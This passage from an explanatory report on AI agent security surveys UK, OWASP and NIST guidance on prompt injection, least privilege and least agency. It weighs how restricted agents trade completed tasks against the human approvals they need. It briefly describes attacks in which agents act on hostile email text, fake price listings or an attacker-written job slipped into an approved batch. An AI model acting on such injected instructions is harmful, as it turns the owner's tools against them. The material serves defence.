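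In advice written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C assumes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He therefore advises them to use ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement, to restrict what the system can do. For example, a model that reads email from outside the organisation should not have access to privileged tools. If the remaining risk is too great, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

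OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications the same month, with the hijacking of an agent's goals listed first. Security specialists have long recommended "least privilege", which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. OWASP adds "least agency", or giving an agent only as much independence as its job requires. OWASP relies more heavily than the UK advice on human approval for high-impact actions, although it also lists people's excessive trust in agents as one of the ten risks.

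In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still mostly gathering views on agent security. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how to restrict their access and undo their unwanted actions. In February, NIST proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. NIST's older guide to industrial control systems already limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, according to Koutidis and colleagues.

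The UK advice is the most directly useful of these against attacks through trusted signals. NIST's work on identity should make it easier to trace an agent's actions and withdraw its permissions, but an agent that acts on a false signal is still using its own identity and permissions. The UK advice is about hostile text, however, so the owner of an agent that reads only prices would have to work out which tools count as privileged.

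### Is a limited agent still worth having?

One objection to tight limits is that they take away the reason for having an agent. A banking assistant that completes only 37.5 per cent of its tasks is of little use, and a human who has to approve everything might as well do the work. Zingrillo and colleagues' tests give this objection some support. With Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary agent completed 184 of 361 computer tasks, while COBRA completed 140.

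Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that such comparisons are unfair to the secured agent, because they test it without human help against an unprotected agent that acts without asking anyone. In practice, the owner of an unprotected agent would not let it act without approval. GitHub's coding assistant in the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, asks the user before every tool call that does more than read. Labels could reduce these interruptions, because the agent would need approval only for actions the rules can't clear.

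Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals agents needed for the tasks they completed. On AgentDojo, simple label checks reduced the number by up to a third without lowering the completion rate. A planner that knew the rules in advance, and so could avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily, needed at best about half as many approvals as FIDES.

That planner can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job. This avoids nine interruptions, but if an attacker wrote one of the jobs, a single careless approval authorizes it along with the rest.

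The owner can also give the agent less authority when the stakes are higher. The shop's agent could match any rival's price down to 95 euros by itself. Below that price, it could sell up to five units per rival listing and would have to ask a human before selling more. Most ordinary price changes would then take effect immediately, and the fake listing would still cost the attacker more than it earned.

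This only works if the owner has judged the stakes correctly, and an agent's own permissions can be a poor guide to them. At Cline, the job of sorting bug reports shared a cache with the job that published the company's software, so the stakes were higher than they appeared.
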